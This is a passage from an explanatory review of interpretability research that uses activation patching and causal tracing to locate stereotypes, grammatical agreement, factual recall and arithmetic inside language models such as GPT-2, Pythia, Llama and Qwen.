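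The noise removed only part of the preference. For gender in OLMo 2, the difference in average log probability between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 0.241, and the noise reduced it by 0.096. Across the models and kinds of bias, the noise removed between 29% and 85% of the preference. The rest may not be a stereotype about the group, because a model can give "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" in such a sentence whichever country it names. Causal tracing can follow only the part that the noise removes.

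In the models before chat training, restoring the hidden state after the first layer, at the word for the group, recovered between 45% and 82% of the lost gender preference. As with the GPT-2 embeddings, the design makes an early peak likely, since the noise entered at the same word just one layer earlier. The differences between the models are harder to explain this way. Restoring the output of the first few MLP layers instead recovered most of the lost preference in Llama 3.2, but only 14% in OLMo 2.

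Yahia and colleagues also tested how these preferences are affected by post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They patched hidden states from the model before post-training into the assistant, and vice versa. When they patched the group word in the first layer, the share of the preference recovered was within 0.024 of the share recovered by patching a model with its own hidden states. The assistant could evidently still use the earlier model's representations of these groups. The strength of the stereotypes changed modestly. For professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, though the Llama change was too small to distinguish from zero.

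The same study links the stereotypes to the training text. The researchers counted how often the group and the description occurred together in samples of each model's training data. At the start of training, these counts were unrelated to the model's preferences in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. From step 2,000 onwards, models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its group and description occurred together more often in the samples. This correlation provides evidence about where the knowledge came from, which patching alone cannot do.

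*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a larger change after post-training in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. When the model was asked directly whether it agreed with statements linking black people to guilt, weapons or other negative things, its agreement fell from 49.6% before post-training to 8.1% after. But when the prompt only asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with such items, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative item rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where chance would be 50%.

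The team tested how the 8-billion-parameter model interpreted "black" and "white" by copying its hidden states for those words from the pairing task into a new prompt, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. States from the post-trained model pushed the answer towards colour, while states from the original model were close to neutral. When the task used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model's states pushed the answer strongly towards race. The post-trained model can therefore represent race, but tends not to in the ambiguous task with "black" and "white".

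Sun and colleagues then patched in the other direction, inserting the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the pairing prompts. The rate of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and patching early layers worked best. This is good evidence that how the model interprets the words affects its answer. The researchers suggest that recognizing race activates learned safeguards against biased answers, which is plausible, but these patches do not isolate any safeguard. The study is compatible with Yahia and colleagues' findings, because post-training can leave an association in place and still change which prompts bring it out.

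Researchers disagree about which layers matter most for bias. *BiasEdit* (2025) found the largest effects in GPT-2 medium in the lower MLP layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated phrasing and found that patching the first eight of 28 layers shifted the output most. The effect fell only gently in later layers, from about 6.6 to 5.4 on a measure of how much the whole output distribution changed. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that place attention heads and neurons associated with bias mainly in the final layers.

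In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. Probes detected stereotyped answers best in the middle layers, but the estimated influence on the output peaked in the last layer, 36% to 53% of the network's depth later. They estimated this influence with attribution patching, a fast linear approximation to activation patching. A late peak is partly built into this measurement because the prediction comes directly from the last layer.

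Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which word the researchers patched. Information about the group starts at the group's own word, in the early layers, and has to reach the last word before the model can use it in a prediction. *BiasEdit* found both early effects at the word for the group and late effects at the word just before the description in one model. Other studies measure something else. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) ranked features in GPT-2 by how differently they respond to stereotyped and other text, and found high-ranking features in all 12 layers. That ranking shows where the model's internal values differ, which need not be where they affect the answer.

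*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) asked models to guess a patient's race from clinical notes that contained only indirect cues, such as language or country. The researchers identified one group of neurons associated with explicit racial terms and another associated with indirect cues. Intervening on the first group changed the models' guesses more, even though the notes contained no explicit terms. Because the interventions amplified neurons by factors of 5 to 20, they show that these neurons can change the guess, but they don't show how much the neurons contribute at their normal strength.

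### Subject–verb agreement

Grammar makes a cleaner test than stereotypes because everyone agrees on the right answer. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, took the method from the gender study and applied it to the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb. They generated sentences from templates, so that the model could not simply rely on familiar word combinations, and sampled 300 prompts for each of six structures:

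| Structure | Example | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete **confuses** | Nothing |
| Inside a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers **like** | Nothing |
| One adverb | The kids gently **admire** | An adverb |
| Two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately **avoids** | Two adverbs |
| Prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars **approves** | A phrase with another noun |
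| Relative clause | The farmer that the parents love **confuses** | A clause with another noun and verb |

The swap changes the number of the subject, for example from "athlete" to "athletes", so the right verb becomes the wrong one. If R is the odds of the right form over the wrong one, the total effect for a prompt is:

total effect = R(singular subject) × R(plural subject) − 1

A model that favoured the right verb by 40 to 1 in both sentences would have a total effect of 1,599. When the verb directly followed the subject, the average effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of the model. These correspond to odds very roughly between 30 to 1 and 70 to 1. Networks with random weights had effects close to zero, so the models had learned the agreement rule from text. The gender effects were all smaller, below 250, as one would expect, because the agreement rule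 holds for nearly every sentence in the training text and the stereotype is only a tendency.

Adverbs between subject and verb raised the total effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming. Phrases and clauses that contained another noun lowered it. Two adverbs separate the subject and verb by as many words as a short prepositional phrase does, so the type of material matters more than the distance. In every structure, the models also favoured the right verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones. Unlike in the pronoun puzzles, larger models did not have larger effects. Earlier studies had found that larger models choose the right verb more often, but they can do so without favouring it more strongly when they are right.

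Finlayson and colleagues then patched individual neurons and averaged the strongest 5% in each layer. In the two structures where the verb directly follows the subject, the indirect effects kept growing towards the top layer. In the other four, they peaked in the bottom layers and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. A single adverb between the subject and verb was enough to produce this second pattern. Transformer-XL showed the same split, while XLNet showed something like the second pattern for every structure. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL learned two mechanisms for agreement and XLNet learned one.

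The two patterns show that information about the subject's number takes different routes, but they don't establish that the model learned two separate rules. If the patched neurons are those at the changed word, as in the gender study, the structure of a Transformer explains much of the difference. In "The athlete", the subject is the last word, so the model predicts the verb from the subject's own hidden state, and even the top layer can affect the answer. In "The kids gently", the model predicts the verb from "gently", and attention heads must already have carried the number over from "kids", so the top layer at "kids" can't affect the answer. XLNet makes its prediction at a separate placeholder for the missing word, so its subject is never in the last position.

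The overlap between neurons is further evidence of how general the rule is. For each pair of structures, the team counted how many of the top 5% of neurons in a layer were the same. They compared these counts with a similarity table they had drawn up from features such as the presence of an adverb, a relative clause or another noun. No one had taught the models which sentences are alike in structure, but in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, structures that were more alike shared more neurons. Transformer-XL showed a similar trend, and XLNet a noisier one. These results are from the best-matching layer of each model, so the agreement is probably weaker in other layers.

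Attention heads gave consistent results for the pronoun puzzles but not for agreement. A likely reason is that both studies patched attention weights, which determine where a head looks. Changing "she" to "he" can redirect a head from one person to another, but changing "athlete" to "athletes" should only change the content the head carries, which attention weights do not include.

### Questions, clefts and the word "any"

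Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patched the outputs of attention heads, which do include the content. They mainly asked how broadly a mechanism applies. One word swap can show that a model uses a distinction in one kind of sentence. To find out whether the model has learned something more general, researchers have to repeat the experiment in sentences that follow the same grammatical principle with different wording, and see whether the same parts of the model respond.

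Their first principle concerns filler-gap dependencies. The sentence "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there because "who" (the filler) already supplies the object of "liked", leaving an empty place (the gap) after the verb. "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her". Kumon and Yanaka tested seven constructions of this kind, including direct questions ("who did the girl choose"), relative clauses, and pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is").

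They patched one component at a time and measured how far the log odds moved towards the other sentence's continuation. In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, the same three attention heads stood out at the last word across the constructions. Two were in layer 7 and one in layer 9, counting from zero. The pattern suggests that early MLP layers process the filler, middle-layer heads carry the information to the verb, and later MLP layers turn it into a prediction. The same heads stood out in 20 sentences from real English text.

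A control task helped rule out the possibility that these heads just move any important word over a similar distance. In sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", the experimenters swapped "Paris" for "Rome" and measured the shift in the model's prediction from "France" to "Italy". The distance was similar to that in the grammar experiments, but the pattern of effects was clearly different, so the heads do something that recalling a country does not require.

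The second principle governs words such as "any" and "ever", which sound natural only in certain contexts. "No student has liked any" is fine, but "The student has liked any" is not. Linguists have long tried to explain all the permitted contexts with a single rule. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight of these contexts, including negation, conditionals, questions and superlatives, and found no common mechanism. With negation, the information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other contexts. The heads and MLP layers with the strongest effects differed between conditionals and superlatives. These differences appeared even though all eight contexts led to the same two words, which should have made them look more alike.

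The positive result is nevertheless more secure than the negative one. The same three heads are unlikely to turn up in construction after construction by chance. Failing to find a common pattern might mean that the model handles each context separately, or that patching one component at a time missed a common step. The researchers' explanation is that "any" depends on meaning as well as structure, and that the meanings of negation, questions and superlatives differ.

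They also tested whether the three heads help the model judge whole sentences. They multiplied the heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and ran Pythia 1B on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Stronger outputs improved or preserved accuracy in nearly all the filler-gap tests, including types of gap absent from the patching experiments. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement also improved, but only when another noun came between subject and verb. Accuracy on sentences with "any" did not noticeably improve. The heads therefore seem to track longer-range structure in general, a broader function than the word swaps alone had suggested.

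Boguraev and colleagues (2025) had also found shared structure across filler-gap constructions, using distributed alignment search. This method uses labelled examples to learn one direction in the network's internal values, then swaps only the part of the values that lies along it. Kumon and Yanaka trained such directions on some constructions and tested them on another. The scores fluctuated when the test sentences used new vocabulary and templates, while ordinary patching gave consistent results. Even with familiar vocabulary, the trained method gave weaker effects than patching in the attention outputs of early and middle layers, though its results were closer to patching's for individual heads. A trained method can learn features of its examples along with the grammar, so its findings need testing on different sentences.

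Pythia's developers released copies of the model from many points in training, which let Kumon and Yanaka follow the mechanism as it formed. They compared embedded questions ("The man knows who...") with pseudo-clefts, which are about 15 times rarer in a collection of annotated English web text. The effects of patching hidden states were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000 for embedded questions, but still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. The model eventually used the same heads for both constructions, so it acquired the shared mechanism for one before the other. Frequency is a natural explanation for the delay, though the two constructions also differ in form.

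Larger Pythia models and two sizes of Gemma 3 also had a shared mechanism for filler-gap sentences. Models with more layers tended to complete the process earlier in the network. All these experiments were in English, where word order expresses much of the grammar.

### Shared units for different kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, also asked how widely models reuse the same parts for grammar, but selected those parts differently. They adapted a method from brain imaging, where researchers look for regions that respond more to one kind of stimulus than another. They ran seven models, with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters, on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from each of BLiMP's 67 grammatical tests. For each test, they picked the 1% of a model's units whose activity differed most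 between the two kinds of sentence.

Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their units. The sets for tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") shared 69% on average, and those for tests of subject–verb agreement shared 40%. Sets for different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23%, while sets for agreement tests shared 6% to 8% with those for other grammatical tests. No unit in any model appeared in the sets for all 67 tests, which is evidence against a general-purpose grammar module.

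Some of the units shared between kinds of agreement may respond to anything unexpected, rather than to agreement in particular. When the researchers replaced nouns or verbs to make sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement.

Agreement units also overlapped across languages. In Gemma 3, the units found by agreement tests in English and Russian overlapped by about 10%, and those found in English and Chinese by about 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs of languages with more similar grammar tended to share more subject–verb agreement units.

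This procedure finds units that react to an error, whether or not they affect the model's choice. Finlayson and colleagues selected neurons by how much each one changed the odds of the right verb, and Kumon and Yanaka selected heads in much the same way. Kryvosheieva and colleagues intervened only after selecting the units, by setting them to zero. This lowered accuracy on the corresponding test by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for the same number of random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 to 0.8 in DeepSeek.

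Zeroing the units selected for subject–verb agreement shows that they matter for that kind of agreement. To show that two kinds of agreement rely on the same mechanism, researchers would have to disable only the units selected for both and find that performance on both drops. Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses primarily correlational and say that further interventions are needed to establish the shared units' role.

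## Hiding and restoring the subject of a fact

A fact concerns one particular subject, whereas the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs covers nearly every noun. To continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model must normally have learned something about the Space Needle. Researchers describe such a fact as a subject (Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). They hide the subject from the model, restore one piece of the network's response to it at a time, and see which pieces make the model predict the object again. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced this procedure and called it causal tracing.

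### Three runs on one prompt

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown". The experimenter saves every internal value and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Noisy run.** The model processes the same prompt, but the experimenter adds random numbers to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need", "le") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's own token vectors. The other words stay intact, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
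3. **Restored run.** The experimenter repeats the noisy run but overwrites the hidden state for one token at one layer with its value from the clean run. The rest of the network computes as usual.

The total effect here is the drop in the probability of the right answer from the clean run to the noisy run. A state's indirect effect is how much of that lost probability returns when the experimenter restores that state. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the states that can restore the probability of the right answer.

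Meng and colleagues drew this map for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and averaged it over 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly. The statements come from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the study. It covers facts such as the sport an athlete plays ("LeBron James plays the sport of"), the city of a landmark, the developer of a product and the place where someone died. In the clean runs, the right word had an average probability of 27.0%. Noise reduced this to 8.47%, and they report the total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

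States in two places had large indirect effects. One, as expected, was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers. The other was the last token of the subject ("le") in the middle layers. Restoring the state at this token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the total effect. (An appendix to the paper gives a smaller recovery, from 8.47% to 15.0%, or about 6.5 points.)

Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately to find out which components matter at these two places. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Zhang and Nanda's comparisons showed that both the noise and the grouping of layers raise the MLP peak.

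The averages also have exceptions. Meng and colleagues found that the decisive word was "Windows" in a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" in one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, rather than the last word of either name. In a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the model guessed from the French title. In another prompt, restoring any state within a musician's name had little effect, and the model seemed to guess "piano" from the word "performing".

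The general pattern held when the researchers also added noise to the token after the subject, and when they matched the noise to the distribution of real token vectors. With much weaker noise, the total effect was too small to trace. The same early MLP peak appeared in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, though in different layers. *pyvene* (2024), which presents a software library for such interventions, reproduced the main map for GPT-2 XL.

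### What the middle MLP layers add

Restoring the state at the last subject token could help in two ways. The state might already contain the city, which attention heads would then carry to the end of the prompt. Or it might only identify the Space Needle, and later layers would still have to supply the city.

Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a hidden state as before while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run, so that the MLP layers could not respond to the restored state. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The effect of the lowest-layer states must therefore have come through the MLP layers. When they froze the attention outputs instead, lower and higher layers did not differ in this way.

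The researchers concluded that middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has learned about it, which attention then copies to the last token. They also conjectured that any of these layers could equally well store any given fact. The test supports the first idea better than the second, because an average over 1,000 facts cannot show where any one fact is stored. The test also combines a clean state with MLP outputs computed from a noisy subject, which the network would never do by itself. To test storage more directly, Meng and colleagues edited the weights of one middle MLP layer.

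### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which states are sufficient to restore an answer, but not how the information reaches the last token. Only attention can carry it there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, therefore tested which attention connections are necessary. They left the prompt intact and stopped the last token from attending to chosen words in a band of neighbouring layers.

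The experiment used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which a well-trained model correctly completes with "Apple". Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The relation had its effect in earlier layers than the subject regardless of which came first in the sentence.

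Geva and colleagues explain these results with a three-step account of recall.

**The model enriches the subject.** To see what a hidden state contains, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the state to word scores as if it were the model's final state. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They compared the top 50 words for each subject with the vocabulary of Wikipedia paragraphs about it. In the upper layers, close to half the words matched. When they set the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero at the last subject token, the share of matching words fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention.

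These words are associations, and some are wrong. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is also only approximate, especially in early layers.

In "Beats Music is owned by", information about the relation, ownership, reaches the last token. At that position, the model can then select the owner from everything it associates with Beats Music.

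**Attention extracts the answer.** In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top word in the attention output at the last token matched the final prediction in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In the subject's own hidden state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. But the extraction depended on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention heads the subject's less processed hidden states from earlier layers, the share of prompts with an extraction fell by up to half.

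This account gives early MLP layers a larger role than Meng and colleagues' account does and, unlike theirs, places some of the knowledge in attention. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights alone link one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Such a head may add part of the fact itself, rather than only copy a fact that an MLP layer has already retrieved.

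### Recall or guesswork

Both studies count a right answer as recall, but the model could also get it from a surface cue. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 GPT-2 XL prompts that Geva and colleagues had used. They judged that the model probably relied on such cues for 510 of them. They also found 365 prompts whose subjects were so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized the fact.

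To separate these cases, Saynova and colleagues built new sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They sorted the model's predictions into four groups:

- **Exact recall:** the answer is correct and stable across different wordings, the subject is well known, and the filters find no surface cue that would give the answer away. A subject's popularity on Wikipedia served as a measure of whether the model was likely to have memorized the fact.
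- **Heuristic:** the answer is stable, but the subject is an invented person, so the model can't have memorized anything about them. It may infer a nationality from the name, or simply favour "London" after the words "was born in".
- **Guess:** the answer is of the right type, such as a city, but changes with the wording.
- **Ordinary text:** the sentence does not call for a fact.

An answer counted as stable if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. The researchers then ran causal tracing and the attention-blocking test on each group. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

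| Group | Where restoring MLP outputs helped most | Drop from blocking the subject | Drop from blocking other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Last subject token, middle layers | 80% | As little as 15% |
| Heuristic | No clear position | Almost none | About 20% |
| Guess | Last token, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | Last token, late layers | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall produced the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had found. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesses in roughly equal numbers, the average still peaked at the last subject token. The average was therefore misleading for about two-thirds of the prompts.

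The result strengthens the case that middle MLP layers contribute to recall, because the peak is clearest where recall is most likely and disappears where there is nothing to recall. It also weakens any claim about a particular prompt that rests only on the average. A small classifier correctly identified a prompt's group from its indirect effects alone 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance.

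Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting filters miss some surface cues, and the GPT-2 XL set for exact recall contains only 191 distinct facts. Their results also varied with the probability of the answer, which tended to be higher for exact recall. Park and Jo (2026) provide a partial check in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which divides correct answers from four newer models into thirds by probability. The peak was highest in the top third, but it was at the last subject token in the early to middle layers in all three. Confidence could therefore explain some of the difference in peak height between Saynova and colleagues' groups, but it is less likely to explain the difference in position.

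Models also learn heuristics. A model that places the invented person Kye Ji-Su in South Korea has learned a regularity about Korean names, but it would be a mistake to count its answer as knowledge of a person.

### Other model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT models and Llama 2. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 correctly answered facts in each of 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter version it had the largest. The researchers conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

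They also tested distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which start from either a Qwen or a Llama model. Those built on Qwen had strong early attention effects, and those built on Llama did not. The pattern therefore seems to come from the base model and to survive later training.

Cutting components out of the path gave a different result. Choe and colleagues found the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated and froze the component's outputs there at their noisy values. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

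| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, the MLP layers matter most in every model, including the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to attention, which can send information by other routes when one is blocked. They trust a third test more, in which they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models, but also in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, so the difference does not hold strictly between families.

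Another explanation could reconcile the first two tests. A name such as "Space Needle" spans several tokens, and early attention has to combine them at the last one before the model can identify the subject. Restoring these attention outputs would let the model identify the subject again, and the MLP layers could then supply the facts. Freezing the MLP layers would remove the effect, while freezing attention would do little once the name was complete. Under this interpretation, early attention in Qwen assembles the name and need not store the fact. Choe and colleagues' experiments do not rule this out, since zeroing early attention would also prevent the model from identifying the subject.

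More recent evidence also favours the MLP layers. Park and Jo traced a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and found that early MLP layers at the last subject token had the main effect, while early attention had a smaller one. They found the main effect in the same place in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Park and Jo were mainly interested in masked diffusion models, which begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In an ordinary language model, the last subject token is the first that can draw on the whole name, so recall could naturally begin there. In a diffusion model, every token can attend to the whole prompt, so recall could begin at any of them. Yet two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, had their early peak at the same token, again mainly in the MLP layers.

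Dream might have inherited this pattern, because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it is stronger evidence. But the peaks were lower than in ordinary models. Among facts that the models answered with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was between 18% and 57% as high as Llama's, so recall seems to involve more tokens and layers.

### Recall across languages

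A model that can name the capital of France in both English and Spanish may have learned one fact or two. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, looked for the mechanisms of recall in English and ten other languages. They studied EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5, which has one network that processes the prompt and another that writes the answer. Some combinations of model and language produced too few correct answers to analyse. EuroLLM, for example, answered 2,332 of the facts correctly in English but only 31 in Persian.

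Causal tracing showed the early MLP peak at the last subject token in EuroLLM and mT5, with similar patterns across languages. XGLM had no such peak even in English, so its absence can't be due to the language of the prompt. In all three models, late MLP layers were also important at the end of the prompt, where attention had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL.

Fierro and colleagues then used ordinary prompts without noise. They copied the hidden state at the last token of an English prompt into the same layer and position of another prompt:

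- When they copied from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is", there were layers at which the answer became "Berlin". The copied state had brought the relation with it, but the subject still came from the second prompt.
- When they copied from "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (The official language of France is), EuroLLM and XGLM often answered "París", in Spanish. In these layers, the state carried the relation but not yet the language.
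- When both prompts asked for a capital but differed in language and country, copying from slightly later layers often produced the second country's capital in English. By then, the state carried the language as well as the relation.

These swaps directly support the second step in Geva and colleagues' account, in which the relation reaches the last token before the answer does. They also suggest that the subject's hidden state is largely independent of language, because a request formed in English can retrieve an answer from a subject named in Spanish. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers, so the experiment could not separate them.

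Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, used the logit lens to follow answers through a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. When the model answered Japanese prompts correctly, the English answer usually came to rank first around layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. The researchers propose that the model recalls facts through an English-centred mechanism and then converts the answer into the language of the prompt.

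This suggests that recall can fail in two ways. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to convert it into the right word. In the other 78.3%, the right answer never ranked first in English either. To test the first explanation, Lu and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states when translating a word and when recalling a fact, and added it to the states during recall. The rate of correct conversion rose from about 40% to 68%, so some of the English answers the model had failed to convert were usable.

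Larger models also appear to use the same layers for different languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traced facts about cities in four models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and found similar maps regardless of the prompt's language. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models store these facts in approximately the same places. But a layer has many millions of weights, so two copies of a fact could occupy the same layer without sharing any of them.

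Controlling what a model learns in each language tests more directly whether it shares facts between them. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every mention of the tested subjects from the Persian part of a model's training text but left the English part intact. Under the strictest test, which included plausible wrong answers, the model showed very little transfer of facts from English to Persian. This is a hard case because the two languages have different scripts and almost no vocabulary in common. Still, it shows that a model may need training text about a subject in both languages before a shared recall mechanism is of any use.

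### Spoken prompts

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can recall the same facts when the subject is spoken instead of written. It studies SpiritLM, a model made by training Llama 2 on a mixture of text and speech. SpiritLM converts a recording into discrete sound tokens and processes them in the same Transformer as written words.

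The researchers used a speech synthesizer to read the factual prompts from the GPT-2 XL study aloud. They located the subject in each recording by aligning the sound with the written text, added noise to the subject's tokens, and restored internal values as before. SpiritLM answered in writing. With written prompts, its map was nearly identical to that of the Llama 2 model it was built on, so training on speech had barely changed the original pattern. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, though still detectable around the subject in both MLP and attention layers.

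Poor audio could account for part of the difference. A speech recognizer got 19% of the words wrong when it transcribed the prompts, and names are especially hard to recognize. But Modica and colleagues kept only prompts that SpiritLM answered correctly or nearly correctly from speech, so the model must have recognized most of the subjects well enough. They suspect that it represents speech and text too differently for the recall mechanism it learned from text to work fully on speech.

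The method may also underestimate the effect. A spoken name can span many sound tokens, so restoring the state of one sound token restores less of the subject than restoring one written token does. Modica and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the model really recalls facts differently from speech or whether the difference comes from the limits of matching sound tokens to words. Restoring all the sound tokens of a word together would be one way to find out.

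## Comparing arithmetic, facts and other kinds of knowledge in one model

GPT models rely heavily on the early and middle MLP layers at the subject tokens when they recall a fact. If arithmetic depended on other parts of the same network, this would support Rocchetti and Ferrara's view that mediation analysis can reveal which domain of knowledge is active.

Arithmetic and facts may depend most heavily on different layers of a model, or on different neurons within the same layer. The model may even have an arithmetic module, a set of parts that is sufficient for arithmetic, necessary for it, and of little use for anything else. Showing that such a module exists is much harder than showing a difference between layers, because researchers also have to test tasks outside arithmetic.

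### Swapping the numbers in a calculation

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) compared arithmetic with two other tasks in GPT-J. The arithmetic questions covered the four basic operations, and each prompt began with two solved examples. The model answered 67.8% of the questions correctly.

Suppose the two questions are "How much is 12 plus 5?" and "How much is 30 plus 9?" The experimenter patches the output of one MLP or attention layer at one token from the first question into the second, and measures how far the prediction moves from 39 towards 17:

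indirect effect = ½ × (factor by which 17 becomes more likely + factor by which 39 becomes less likely) − 1

If the patch doubles the probability of 17 and halves that of 39, the effect is 1.

The effects were large in the first MLP layer at the two numbers and, at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. This suggests that attention moves the numbers to the last token, where late MLP layers calculate the result. But a late layer could also have a large effect if it only passes on the numbers.

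To separate these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a part that carries only the first number from one run to the other would turn the second question into 25 + 18 and disturb the answer. Copying a part that outputs the result should change nothing, because it would output 32 in both runs. In the experiment, the attention layers kept their effect, while the late MLP layers lost most of theirs.

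The researchers summarized this with a measure of relative importance. For each MLP layer at each token, they took the logarithm of 1 plus the indirect effect. They added up these values for the upper half of the layers at the last token, and divided by the sum for all MLP layers at all tokens. The results for GPT-J were:

| What changes between the two prompts | Share due to late MLP layers at the last token |
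|---|---|
| The numbers in a calculation | 40.2% |
| The numbers, written as words | 27.8% |
| The operator, such as "sum" to "product" | 31.4% |
| The numbers, but not the result | 4.4% |
| A number to retrieve from the prompt | 8.7% |
| The subject of a fact | 4.2% |

The retrieval prompts were questions like "Paul has 6 apples and 9 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The answer is a number, but the model only has to copy it. The low share for this task shows that the late layers do more than put a number into words. Three other models, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA trained on arithmetic, had shares of 33% to 43% on calculations and 6% to 8% with the result fixed.

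The formula exaggerates the drop in the fixed-result test. When both questions have the same answer, a patch that doubles its probability counts as both a gain of 1 and a loss of ½, which average to an effect of only 0.25. Small changes shrink even more. Stolfo and colleagues also measured the absolute change in log probability, which avoids this cancellation, and reached the same conclusions.

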